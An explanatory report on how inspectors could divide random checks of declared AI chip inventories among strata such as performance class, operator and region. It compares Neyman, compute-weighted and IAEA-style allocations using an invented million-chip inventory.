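# Choosing strata for AI chip inspections by accelerator generation, operator and region

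## Declared chip inventories, strata and the purpose of sampling

AI chips are processors designed for the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence systems. The largest systems need thousands of these chips, and only a few firms can make the most advanced ones. Researchers have therefore proposed that countries which agree to limit AI development should declare their chips to an inspectorate, much as most countries already declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors would visit data centers to confirm that the declared chips are there. With hundreds of thousands or millions of chips on the list, they could check only a random sample. They can use stratified sampling, which means sorting the chips into groups, called strata, and sampling each group at its own rate. Inspectors could sort the chips by computing power, type of operator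 or region, and the choice affects how many chips they have to check and which kinds of cheating they are likely to miss.

As of early December 2026, no international agreement appears to require AI chip inspections. Ten countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. The declaration aims to combat the unauthorized transfer or misuse of AI technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). A Korean news report, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (Park, 2026), adds that the signatories will form working groups. Neither account mentions chip inspections.

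US export control is the closest existing example of this practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces controls on chip exports, already uses on-site inspections. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how BIS or an accredited auditor could conduct one. The inspector would collect the operator's inventory list and rack map beforehand, then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips on site. The list is the weak point because BIS records show cumulative shipments, not which chips are in a building today. Only data centers with a special authorization, called Data Center Validated End Users, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

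### What a country would declare

Baker (2023) set out the first detailed scheme for chip accounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The scheme is meant to show that inspectors could verify chip accounts mainly with methods that have worked in nuclear arms control, and Baker labels it "not a policy suggestion".

Under Baker's hypothetical agreement, each country ensures that every cutting-edge AI chip on its territory carries a unique identifier. It declares each chip's existence, location, specifications and identifier to an international organization and keeps the declaration up to date. It does the same for the machines that make the chips. Data-center chips may be kept only in production plants, data centers, storage sites and sites that destroy old chips, except during time-limited transit between them. The scheme is meant to detect whether a country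 keeps many chips at undeclared locations or many chips that lack the required design features.

Later proposals describe the list in more detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that countries report the data centers that house AI chips and keep a registry of those chips, and that inspectors then confirm the presence of a random sample. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of existing chips, so compiling the first list would take real work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes draft treaty text. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party would submit a register giving the location, type, quantity, serial numbers (where available) and interconnections of its AI chips, and would update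 it at least every 90 days. Parties would announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. The drafters concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would have organizations declare their ownership and use of large computing clusters, and regard a list of individual chips as helpful but not strictly necessary. The sampling discussed here does require such a list, because inspectors need serial numbers to draw from. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found a chip location registry in seven of them and on-site inspectors in seven.

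Together, these proposals would have inspectors sample from a declared inventory, which is a list of AI chips that a country gives them, showing each chip's model, serial number, operator and location.

Sampling from such a list can show that a declared chip is absent or fake, but it cannot find undeclared chips. For those, Baker relies on other measures, such as counting the chips in server rooms, satellite images, and challenge inspections of suspect places. The number of undeclared chips could be large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but identified the facilities of only 15%. They expect that as violations require less computing power, the search for hidden facilities will fail before the other parts of an agreement do.

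### What a chip check consists of

In the simplest inspection, inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the declared inventory, ask the operator to show them those chips, and compare the numbers. Baker calls this a "diversion detection inspection" and takes the procedure from Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a plan for verifying rules on large training runs. Shavit points out that a matching number confirms both that the inspectors have the chip they drew and that the owner has not secretly resold it. In Shavit's plan, the inspectors then read the chip's activity logs and look for physical tampering, which helps verify rules about how chips are used. Those further steps are much harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that rules on data-center computation are not verifiable today and would become so after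 about five years of serious effort. Inspectors can check that a chip is present without the technology still needed to verify those rules.

Shavit suggests that chips could go to a neutral inspection site instead of inspectors visiting the operator's site, which may suit operators who do not want foreigners in their server rooms. Avellar and Grunewald describe a variant for export control in which BIS requests particular chips by serial number and the user has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate.

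An operator who cannot produce a chip might say that it left for another site the day before or that it broke. The proposals try to rule out both excuses. Baker would require data centers and storage sites to hold chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them. The draft by Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as working until the agreement's technical body had certified its destruction.

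Fakes are the more worrying problem. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme included setting out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. An inspector who only read the stickers would have passed all of the replicas. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment runs and examining labels for tampering. A stronger check would be to power on the chip and verify its identity cryptographically. The identification probability is the chance that inspectors recognize a faulty entry once they have sampled it. Most of the calculations below assume it is 100%, which is optimistic if inspectors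 only read labels.

### Why a sample is enough, and when it is not

Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could catalog chip identifiers and check them against declared inventories. This is feasible at a small site, but labor is a limit across a whole country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as deployable now but labor-intensive. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, who studied compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, propose in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that an AI treaty rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring, with on-site inspection as the backstop. Either way, inspectors could make few visits.

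Sampling works here because a serious violation involves many chips. Suppose the inventory lists *N* chips and a violation would remove *M* of them. One random draw misses the violation with probability 1 − *M*/*N*. If the draws are independent, *n* of them all miss with probability (1 − *M*/*N*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of detection that inspectors want, and solving for *n* gives Baker's formula for one round of checks:

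$$n = \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-M/N)}$$

Baker multiplies this by the number of rounds per year. The formula allows for inspectors drawing the same chip twice, so it slightly overstates the required sample.

The number of checks needed for a given chance of detection depends on *M*/*N*, the share of chips involved in the violation. Baker considered a deliberately extreme case with 2.5 billion AI chips in the world and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them, and found that a 90% chance of detection would take between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year. For comparison, Baker roughly estimates that the IAEA already examines 140,000 items a year in its inventories of nuclear facilities, plus 25,000 seals. Shavit, who wanted to sample at least one chip from any large forbidden training run, also found that larger stockpiles require more checks. Catching a run the size of PaLM, a Google language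 model, within 30 days and with 90% probability takes about 3,000 checks a year if the owner has 100,000 H100s, and about 300,000 if the owner has 10 million.

Sampling becomes impractical for detecting small violations. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows chips outside declared facilities only in clusters no more powerful than 16 H100s. To have a 90% chance of detecting that 16 chips were missing from an inventory of a million, inspectors would have to check about 144,000.

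### An invented inventory

Chips differ widely in power, so the number of missing chips is a poor measure of how much computing power is missing. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's computing power divided by that of one Nvidia H100. Scher and colleagues set the H100's speed at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. They acknowledge that other properties, such as memory, also matter, but consider speed the most relevant. A performance class is a group of chip models with similar ratings in H100-equivalents.

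No country has published a declared inventory of its AI chips, so the worked example below uses an invented one. It has a million chips, about a twentieth of the world total that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and the ratings are chosen so that the total computing power is also a million H100-equivalents.

| Performance class | Chips | Rating (H100-equivalents per chip) | Total H100-equivalents | Chips that make up 10,000 H100-equivalents |
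|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 200,000 | 2.5 | 500,000 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 400,000 | 1 | 400,000 | 10,000 |
| Older | 400,000 | 0.25 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 1,000,000 | |

The last column uses a goal quantity of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The goal quantity is the smallest amount of missing or hidden computing power that inspectors want to be likely to notice. It corresponds to Baker's *M*, but measures computing power instead of the number of chips. Choosing it is as much a political decision as a technical one. Ten thousand is at the low end of Baker's range. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it is also roughly the size at which a data center becomes reliably visible to satellites, so a party that diverted less could probably house the chips with little risk of satellites spotting the site. A stricter inspectorate would choose a lower figure and need more checks.

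The detection probability is the chance that inspectors sample and recognize at least one faulty entry when a full goal quantity is missing or hidden. β is the chance that they fail, so a detection probability of 90% means β = 10%.

Suppose inspectors ignore the classes and draw from the whole list. If the missing chips are all H100s, 10,000 entries in a million are faulty, and 230 checks, about one chip in 4,300, give a detection probability of 90%. If the party takes the newest chips instead, it needs only 4,000 to get the same computing power, and the probability falls to 60%. If it takes the oldest, it needs 40,000, and detection is almost certain. Detection varies this much because the checks are spread evenly over chips that differ in computing power. Detection in the H100 case also drops, from 90% to 68%, if inspectors recognize only half of the fakes they sample.

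### Estimating a loss and catching a cheat

Inspectors might sample for either of two purposes, and much of the disagreement about how to divide checks comes from confusing the two.

One purpose of sampling is to estimate how much computing power is missing. Suppose inspectors check 2,000 chips drawn from the whole invented inventory and cannot find 10 of them. The best estimate is that 0.5% of the list is missing, or 5,000 chips, with a standard error of about 1,600. Those 5,000 chips could amount to between 1,250 H100-equivalents, if all are old, and 12,500, if all are new, so the inspectors have to weight each missing chip by its rating. A good sampling plan for this purpose makes the estimate of the total as precise as possible for a fixed number of checks. This approach assumes that which chips are missing was already settled before the inspectors drew up their plan.

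Even an honest inventory will list some chips that are no longer there. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia processors at an American supercomputing center, where the operators physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the owner of a million chips would replace 4,500 a year, and a 90-day-old register would list about 1,100 chips that are gone. Checking 2,000 entries would find two of these on average. A single mismatch therefore justifies a question but not yet an accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest graduated responses to ambiguous findings, from requests for clarification to temporary pauses of computing clusters.

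The other purpose of sampling is to have a good chance of catching a party that chooses where to cheat. Such a party may well know the sampling plan, since the parties to an agreement would have negotiated it, and it will take chips from wherever the inspectors look least. Baker and colleagues state that, in verification systems generally, the chance of detecting a violation is about equal to the chance at the weakest point, because a rational violator goes there. They say this holds if cheating at that point has no serious drawbacks of its own and the violator does not spread the violation over several points. Shavit considers a version of the spreading problem, in which several chip owners each contribute a few chips to a forbidden training run, and addresses it by treating all of them as one large owner. A party could also spread a violation across strata by taking a few chips from each.

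The two purposes can lead to very different samples, as the invented inventory shows. The older chips make up 40% of the list but hold only a tenth of the computing power. Inspectors who wanted to estimate the total, and had no reason to expect large losses among the older chips, could sensibly check few of them. But a party that learned that none of the older chips would be checked could remove 40,000 of them, a full goal quantity, with no risk of discovery. How much protection these chips need depends partly on whether a party would want that many of them, which an estimate of the total does not take into account.

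The standard rule for estimation is Neyman allocation, which gives the most precise estimate of a total for a fixed number of checks. One candidate for detection is compute-weighted allocation, which divides the checks among strata in proportion to their total H100-equivalents.

### What makes a grouping worth using

A stratum is one of the non-overlapping groups into which inspectors sort the declared inventory before drawing a separate random sample from each. The property they sort by is the stratification variable. The allocation is how they divide a fixed number of checks among the strata, and a stratum's sampling rate is the share of its chips that they check. In the invented inventory, 200 checks on the newest class would give a sampling rate of 0.1%.

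Inspectors could sort chips by almost any variable in the declaration, such as building age. They can use four tests to identify the useful ones.

1. Every chip falls in exactly one group. This is harder than it sounds, because one company may own a chip that stands in a second company's building and does work for a third. A rule has to say which company counts. Chips in transit need a rule too.
2. Chips within a group are alike in what matters. For estimation this means that they carry similar computing power and are about equally likely to be missing. For detection it means that a violator would find them about equally attractive and inspectors would find fakes among them about equally hard to recognize.
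3. The groups need different sampling rates or different checks. If inspectors would treat two groups the same way, separating them achieves little beyond insurance against a lopsided draw.
4. Inspectors can check the label. A party that can move chips on paper into a lightly sampled group has found a way around the plan. A declared chip entered under the wrong class, operator or region belongs to a misreported stratum, which is a different fault from leaving the chip off the list.

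A variable that fails the last test can do harm, because it lets the declaring party decide where inspectors check less carefully.

The three strongest candidates for strata are region, operator type and performance class, and they apply at different levels. Region describes a whole site, and so, usually, does operator type, which might separate hyperscalers (companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that run very large cloud data centers) from other civilian operators and from the military. Performance class describes a single chip, and one building can hold several classes. Inspectors can therefore sort sites by operator and region before they travel, which helps them decide which buildings to visit and what access to negotiate, and then sort the chips inside by performance class. To draw a separate sample from each class once they arrive, they would need an inventory with serial numbers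 and a map of the racks, both of which Avellar and Grunewald would have companies submit before a visit. An inspectorate could easily combine the levels by choosing sites by region and operator and then, within each site, checking the newest chips at a higher rate than the old ones.

The largest simplification in the arithmetic also concerns sites. All the calculations with the invented inventory, here and below, assume that inspectors can draw any chip independently of the building it stands in. Suppose the million chips stood in 100 buildings of 10,000 each. A random draw of 230 serial numbers would send inspectors to about 90 of the buildings, which few inspectorates could manage. They would rather visit 10 buildings and check 23 chips in each. If the missing H100s came evenly from every building, the detection probability would still be 90%. But if the party had emptied one building completely,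 the inspectors would have a 10% chance of visiting it, however many chips they checked elsewhere. Clustering in buildings therefore raises the numbers needed, most of all when the violator knows how few buildings the inspectors can reach.

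## Neyman allocation: dividing checks to estimate missing computing power

Suppose inspectors can make 1,000 checks and want the best estimate of how much declared computing power is missing. They have sorted the invented inventory into its three performance classes. For each class, they multiply the share of sampled chips they cannot find by the number of chips in the class and by the chips' rating, then add the three results. Because they check only a random sample, the total will be too high or too low, and the standard error measures the typical size of that error. Neyman allocation divides the 1,000 checks among the classes to make the standard error as small as possible.

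The rule gives each stratum *h* a number of checks proportional to $N_h S_h$:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_j N_j S_j}$$

Here *n* is the total number of checks, $N_h$ is the number of chips in the stratum, and $S_h$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the quantity of interest varies between chips in the stratum. Larger strata get more checks because a mistake about them affects more chips, and more varied strata get more because a few chips are less likely to represent the rest.

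For missing computing power, the standard deviation has a simple form. A chip that is present adds nothing to the missing total, and a chip that is gone adds its full rating $c_h$. If a share $p_h$ of the stratum is missing, the average is $c_h p_h$ and the average of the squares is $c_h^2 p_h$. Subtracting the square of the first from the second and taking the root gives

$$S_h = c_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

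Doubling a chip's rating therefore doubles its stratum's checks relative to other strata, but the missing share has to rise about fourfold to have the same effect.

Auditors face almost the same problem with false claims. Norris (2018), in *Sample Design for Audit Populations*, studied audits of California's Medicaid program and first assumed that auditors either allow or reject each claim in full. If all the claims are for the same amount, Norris's variance formula reduces to the square of the expression above. A weaker chip in place of the declared one would be a partial error, since only part of the rating is missing. Norris proved that a sample size conservative enough for all-or-nothing errors is also large enough for partial ones, at least when every partial error is the same fraction of the claim.

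### Why the rule works and who found it

The proof needs only algebra. Write $A_h$ for $N_h S_h$ and $A$ for the sum over all strata. As long as inspectors check only a small part of each stratum, the square of the standard error is the sum of $A_h^2/n_h$, and

$$\sum_h \frac{A_h^2}{n_h} = \frac{A^2}{n} + \sum_h \frac{1}{n_h}\left(A_h - \frac{n_h A}{n}\right)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on how the checks are divided. The second is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every $n_h$ equals $nA_h/A$. This is Neyman allocation, and it gives the smallest possible standard error, $A/\sqrt{n}$.

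Neyman (1934) used a fuller version of this rearrangement in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*. The problem arose in a survey of the Polish working class, because workers made up a large part of the population in some districts and almost none in others. The Russian statistician Alexander Tschuprow had already published the result in 1923, which Neyman acknowledged in 1952 after a colleague pointed it out. Fienberg and Tanur (1996), in a history of the period, admit they had to search Tschuprow's papers to find the formula. They attribute Neyman's greater influence to his clear exposition, which practitioners could follow. Kadane (2005), in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, reports a claim that an 1883 paper by Gram came earlier still.

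### A thousand checks in the invented inventory

To use the rule, inspectors need an estimate of the share of chips missing from each class. Suppose that 0.5% of the newest chips, 1% of the H100s and 4% of the older chips are missing, a total of 10,500 H100-equivalents. The table compares Neyman allocation with two simpler ways to divide the checks, one based on the number of chips in each class and the other on each class's computing power.

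| Performance class | Share missing | Missing H100-equivalents | $N_h S_h$ | Checks: Neyman | Checks: by chip count | Checks: compute-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0.5% | 2,500 | 35,300 | 373 | 200 | 500 |
| H100 | 1% | 4,000 | 39,800 | 420 | 400 | 400 |
| Older | 4% | 4,000 | 19,600 | 207 | 400 | 100 |
| Total | | 10,500 | 94,700 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard error (H100-equivalents) | | | | about 2,990 | about 3,340 | about 3,210 |

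Neyman allocation improves precision modestly. It reduces the standard error by about 10% compared with dividing the checks by chip count, and by about 7% compared with compute-weighted allocation. To reach the same precision, inspectors would need about 240 extra checks if they divided them by chip count, or about 150 if they used compute-weighted allocation.

None of the three gives a precise estimate. With a standard error of 2,990, a 95% confidence interval around the true figure would run from about 4,600 to 16,400 H100-equivalents. On average, inspectors would find 14 of their 1,000 chips missing, only two of them from the newest class. Finding one more or one fewer from that class would change the estimate by about 1,340 H100-equivalents. The number of checks matters much more here than how inspectors divide them. Even with the best division, they would need about 9,000 checks to bring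 the standard error down to 1,000.

Sorting the chips into classes barely improves this estimate unless the sampling rates also differ. If inspectors drew 1,000 chips from the unsorted list, the standard error would be about 3,340, the same as with three classes sampled at equal rates. This is because the missing computing power per declared chip is nearly the same in every class, at 0.0125 H100-equivalents for the newest and 0.01 for the other two.

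Sorting can help much more when the groups have different averages. In *Sampling Techniques*, Cochran (1977) estimates the total population of 64 large American cities from a sample of 24. Without sorting, the standard error is 2.37 million people. Separating the 16 largest cities from the other 48, and sampling both groups at the same rate, reduces it to 1.37 million. Taking 12 cities from each group, which is almost exactly what Neyman's rule gives, reduces it to 1.04 million. A chip inventory would look more like this example if one class had lost a large part of its computing power and the others almost none.

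In this inventory, Neyman allocation can improve most on allocation by chip count if only the newest chips are going missing. Inspectors who knew this would make all 1,000 checks on those chips instead of 200, which would cut the variance (the square of the standard error) to a fifth. But a loss concentrated in one class is more likely to be deliberate, and inspectors are then least likely to know in advance where it is.

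### Guessing the missing shares

Inspectors do not know the missing shares beforehand, so they have to divide the checks using estimates. Small departures from the best division barely raise the standard error. For instance, moving 50 checks from the H100s to the older chips raises it only from 2,990 to about 3,020.

Neyman allocation can give a larger standard error than dividing checks by chip count if the inspectors' estimates of the missing shares are badly wrong. Suppose they have the shares reversed, and expect 4% of the newest chips and 0.5% of the older ones to be missing. They would then make 676 checks on the newest chips, 275 on the H100s and only 49 on the older ones. The true standard error would be about 3,930, compared with 3,340 from dividing by chip count. Neyman warned of this, and advised sampling in proportion to the size of the strata when a survey has to serve many unforeseeable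 purposes.

A compromise between proportional and Neyman allocation limits the damage from a wrong guess. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a study published by Statistics Canada, considers allocations on the line between the two and proves that precision is nearly constant around the optimum. In the invented inventory, inspectors who guessed correctly but went only halfway from chip count to Neyman would have a standard error of about 3,080, which keeps three quarters of the gain. If they had the shares backwards, the halfway allocation would give about 3,040 instead of 3,930. That second result is partly luck, since the mistaken guess happens to move the allocation toward the true optimum, but the compromise does protect against an extreme division.

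For inspectors with no view about the missing shares, a better default than chip count is to allocate checks in proportion to each stratum's total computing power, $N_h c_h$. If the missing share $p$ is the same in every stratum, the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ cancels out of the formula, leaving $N_h c_h$. Compute-weighted allocation is therefore Neyman allocation for an inspectorate that expects equal missing shares, whether the common share is 0.1% or 5%.

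A worst-case argument also supports compute-weighting, and it does not require the shares to be equal. Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Minimax unbiased estimation for finite populations with bounded outcomes*, consider a sampler who knows only the range within which each item's value must lie. They show that, among plans whose estimates are right on average, the one with the smallest worst-case error samples each item independently, with a probability proportional to the width of its range and never above one. A declared chip can account for between zero and $c_h$ missing H100-equivalents, so its chance of selection should be proportional to its rating. With an average of 1,000 checks, this gives on average 500 of the newest chips, 400 H100s and 100 older chips. *Screen Before You Add* (2026), a paper on combining AI models, reaches the equivalent result for strata by applying Neyman's formula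 to the largest variance each stratum could have.

Neyman's advice to divide a sample according to stratum size is compatible with this argument for dividing checks according to computing power. He had in mind surveys that asked about many unrelated things, where the number of people was the only sensible measure of size. Inspectors are estimating one quantity, missing computing power, and know the most that each chip can contribute to it, so computing power is a more useful measure for them.

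In the worst case for a stratified sample, though, half the chips in every class are missing, and an inspectorate would notice that without a careful estimate. The argument still holds if inspectors are sure that the missing share is below some limit, such as 5%, and the limit is the same for every class. It fails if they have good reason to think that old chips go missing much more often than new ones. In the worked example, the older class holds a tenth of the computing power but accounts for 37% of the variance under compute-weighted allocation, because 100 checks are too few for a class with so many missing chips.

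### Checks that differ in cost

Inspectors might read a serial number in a minute but need much longer to power on a chip and verify its identity cryptographically. If they use the slower test only on the newest chips, the checks no longer cost the same. Cochran gives the rule for this case. If a check in stratum *h* costs $k_h$, the number of checks should be proportional to

$$\frac{N_h S_h}{\sqrt{k_h}}$$

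This allocation gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget and the smallest budget for a required standard error. Kadane derives it with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard method for optimizing under a constraint. At the best division, the last dollar spent in each stratum must reduce the variance by the same amount. Otherwise, inspectors could reduce the variance further by moving money between strata.

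Suppose a check on a newest chip costs four units and every other check costs one, with a budget of 1,000 units. The rule gives about 136 checks on the newest chips, 306 on the H100s and 151 on the older ones, for a standard error of about 4,110. Inspectors who kept the earlier proportions would run out of money after 472 checks and have a standard error of about 4,360. Because the rule divides by the square root of the cost, a class that is four times as expensive to check gets half as many checks relative to the other classes as it otherwise would, rather than a quarter.

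The formula assumes that every check in a stratum costs the same. This fits data centers poorly, because getting into the building is likely to be the main expense and each further chip costs little. Cochran suggests that when travel costs are substantial, they are better modeled as growing with the square root of the number of checks. Kadane shows how to find the best division of checks under such costs, but the method still gives each stratum its own travel cost. Chips of every class may be in the same building, in which case inspectors pay for the trip only once.

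### Strata small enough to check in full

The formula has no upper limit, so it can assign a stratum more checks than the stratum has units. In Cochran's example, if the sample were 32 cities instead of 24, Neyman's rule would require sampling 16.3 large cities, but there are only 16.

The remedy is to check that stratum in full, subtract those checks from the budget, and apply the formula again to the remaining strata. The leftover checks raise the numbers for the other strata, so another one may now exceed its limit. If it does, the sampler repeats the step. Survey statisticians used this procedure for decades before *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* (2021) formally proved that it gives the best possible division.

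In the invented inventory, the formula would give the newest class more checks than its 200,000 chips only if inspectors could make more than about 537,000 checks in total. This would happen with far fewer checks if inspectors sampled whole sites, because a country might have only a handful of very large ones, and those would vary most in how much computing power could be missing. Checking all the very large sites removes the sampling error for that stratum, but not the error from fakes that inspectors examine and fail to recognize.

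### A stratum where nobody expects a loss

The same formula can also give a stratum no checks. If inspectors expect that no older chips are missing, then $p_h$ and $S_h$ are zero for that class, and all 1,000 checks go to the other two, 470 to the newest chips and 530 to the H100s. The calculated standard error is then about 2,370, lower than for any division in the table. But if 4% of the older chips are missing, the estimate will leave out 4,000 H100-equivalents on average. Inspectors won't be able to detect this error from the sample, whether the chips were lost by accident or taken by a party that knew the plan.

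Neyman had doubts about leaving out a stratum even when no one in the population was hiding anything. In the Polish survey, he objected to skipping districts where only 5% of the people were workers, because those districts could together contain as many workers as the districts where workers made up 60%, and their workers' families might live quite differently. Similarly, each older chip matters little, but there are 400,000 of them.

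Inspectors could first estimate the missing shares from a pilot, a small preliminary sample taken before they divide the main one, as Neyman proposed. A pilot works badly when losses are rare. If inspectors check 100 chips in each class of the invented inventory, there is a 61% chance that they find none of the newest chips missing, and a 75% chance that they find no losses in at least one of the three classes. The formula would then give any class with no observed losses no checks in the main sample. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip in the newest class, the pilot would need about 600 checks there, more than Neyman allocation gives that class in the whole inspection.

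Economists have studied the same failure in experiments, where researchers must divide people between a treatment group and a control group. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, compared an even split with a Neyman split based on a pilot. With a pilot of 20 people and normally distributed outcomes, the even split is more precise unless one group's standard deviation is at least 1.43 times the other's. They also found that the pilot-based split performs worse when outcomes include rare extreme values, which matters for chip inspections because missing chips are rare.

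Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, proposes a more cautious way to use a pilot. For two groups, inspectors would compute a confidence interval for each standard deviation and apply Neyman's formula to the midpoints. A class with no losses in the pilot would still get checks, because the top of its interval is above zero. When the pilot is too small to be informative, Yamin's rule for strata is to sample by population share. That rule assumes that outcomes have the same possible range in every stratum, so for chips with different ratings, the same reasoning would lead to compute-weighted allocation. This seems to be the most sensible use of a pilot, but it would improve little on compute-weighting until the pilot is large. Norris also notes that a pilot makes an audited organization pull its records twice, and a data center would similarly have to admit inspectors twice.

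The simpler solution is to set a minimum number of checks for every stratum. Each stratum already needs at least two, because Cochran's formula for estimating the standard error from the sample does not work with one. *Recursive Neyman Algorithm for Optimum Sample Allocation under Box Constraints* (Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak, 2023) shows how to find the best division when every stratum has both a minimum and a maximum. The procedure first divides the checks by Neyman's rule without exceeding any maximum. Any stratum that comes out at or below its minimum gets exactly the minimum. The procedure then divides the remaining checks among the other strata in the same way, and repeats this until each of the strata left is above its minimum.

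Requiring a minimum number of checks per class reduces precision only slightly. Suppose inspectors wrongly expect no losses among the older chips but insist on at least 100 checks per class. They would make 423 checks on the newest chips, 477 on the H100s and 100 on the older ones. If the true shares are those in the table, the standard error is about 3,180, slightly lower than with compute-weighted allocation. Yamin calls a fixed minimum share a blunt safeguard because it stays the same however informative the pilot was. That is a fair criticism for experiments, but inspectors have reason to want a safeguard that the other side's past behavior cannot weaken.

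Kadane takes a different approach, adding checks one at a time. The method starts with one check in each stratum. The next check always goes where it reduces the variance most for its cost. Raising a stratum from *j* − 1 checks to *j* reduces the variance by

$$\frac{N_h^2 S_h^2}{j(j-1)}$$

If every check costs the same and the missing shares are those in the table, the fourth and sixth checks go to the H100s, the fifth and seventh to the newest chips, and the eighth to the older chips. This order is fixed before the inspection, and wherever the inspectors stop, they will have divided the checks in the best possible way for what they have spent.

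Kadane designed this method for an audit of a government database in which the cost of finding each paper record could have been several times higher or lower than planned. It would suit inspectors who do not know how long an operator will take to present each chip, or whether a visit will end early. The order of checks also stays the same if all the variances are wrong by the same factor. But the decision to stop must not depend on what the inspectors have found, because the usual calculations no longer hold if they stop when the results look clean or carry on when they look bad. Inspectors may find this rule hard to follow when a missing chip sets off a dispute during the visit.

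If inspectors expect no losses in a stratum, Kadane's method gives it one starting check and no more until the other strata have been exhausted, because further checks there appear not to reduce the variance.

None of these replies answers the objection that the missing shares may depend on the plan. A pilot measures only what was missing during the pilot, and a party that means to divert chips can wait until it is over. It can even use the rule to draw checks away from the chips it wants. If it let losses among its older chips rise from 4% to 16%, through careless records or on purpose, Neyman allocation would cut the checks on the newest class from 373 to 316. A minimum number of checks per class limits what a party can gain by choosing the neglected class, but inspectors can't work out how high to set it from a calculation of precision. Wesołowski and colleagues mention minimums that guarantee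 a given precision within each stratum, but calculating those requires a standard deviation that inspectors do not know. Inspectors would have to start from the amount of missing computing power they are determined to detect. For example, if a party needed to take 40,000 of the 400,000 older chips to reach the goal quantity, 22 checks on that class would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing.

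## Dividing checks to catch a deliberate violation

Neyman allocation assumes that the number of missing chips in each stratum is fixed but unknown. That assumption fails when a party chooses which chips to take. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, modeled sampling as a game because the inspected party might tamper with the population that inspectors sample. Inspectors then need to divide their checks in a way that works even if the party has taken the chips least likely to be sampled.

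### The IAEA's sample-size rule

The IAEA has a short formula for this. In a technical manual on safeguards statistics, the IAEA (1982) gives the number of items to check in a stratum as

$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{x/M}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of items in the stratum, *x* is the amount of nuclear material in each item, *M* is the goal quantity and β is the chance of failing to detect its loss. For chips, *x* is the rating in H100-equivalents.

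To derive the rule, suppose a party wants to take the whole goal quantity from one stratum. It does best to leave as few faulty items as possible, so it takes *M*/*x* whole items. If inspectors check *n* of the *N* items at random, each missing item has a chance *n*/*N* of being in the sample, and the chance that the sample misses all of them is about $(1-n/N)^{M/x}$. Setting this equal to β and solving for *n* gives the formula.

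The derivation treats the missing items as if each escaped detection independently, which slightly overstates the sample needed. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that an exact calculation saves at most three checks in any case relevant to safeguards.

For the invented inventory, with a goal quantity of 10,000 H100-equivalents and a detection probability of 95% (β = 0.05), the newest class needs 200,000 × (1 − 0.05^0.00025), or 149.7 checks. The H100s need 119.8 and the older chips 30.0. Rounded up, these are 150, 120 and 30 checks, for a total of 300 on a million chips. The exact calculation would require one fewer check in each class.

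These numbers match compute-weighted allocation almost perfectly. When *x* is tiny compared with *M*, the formula is very close to

$$n \approx \ln(1/\beta)\,\frac{Nx}{M}$$

*Nx* is the stratum's total computing power, and ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3. Each stratum therefore gets three checks for every goal quantity it holds. The newest class holds 50 of the inventory's 100 goal quantities, so it gets 150 of the 300 checks. For 90% detection, each stratum gets 2.3 checks per goal quantity.

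The same pattern appears in the IAEA manual's example of a uranium fuel plant with seven strata and a goal quantity of 1,500 kg. One stratum has 12,000 items of 20 kg each and another has 47,760 items of 5 kg. They hold nearly the same amount of uranium, so they get nearly the same number of checks, 470 and 475, although the second has about four times as many items. The other five strata get 49 checks between them.

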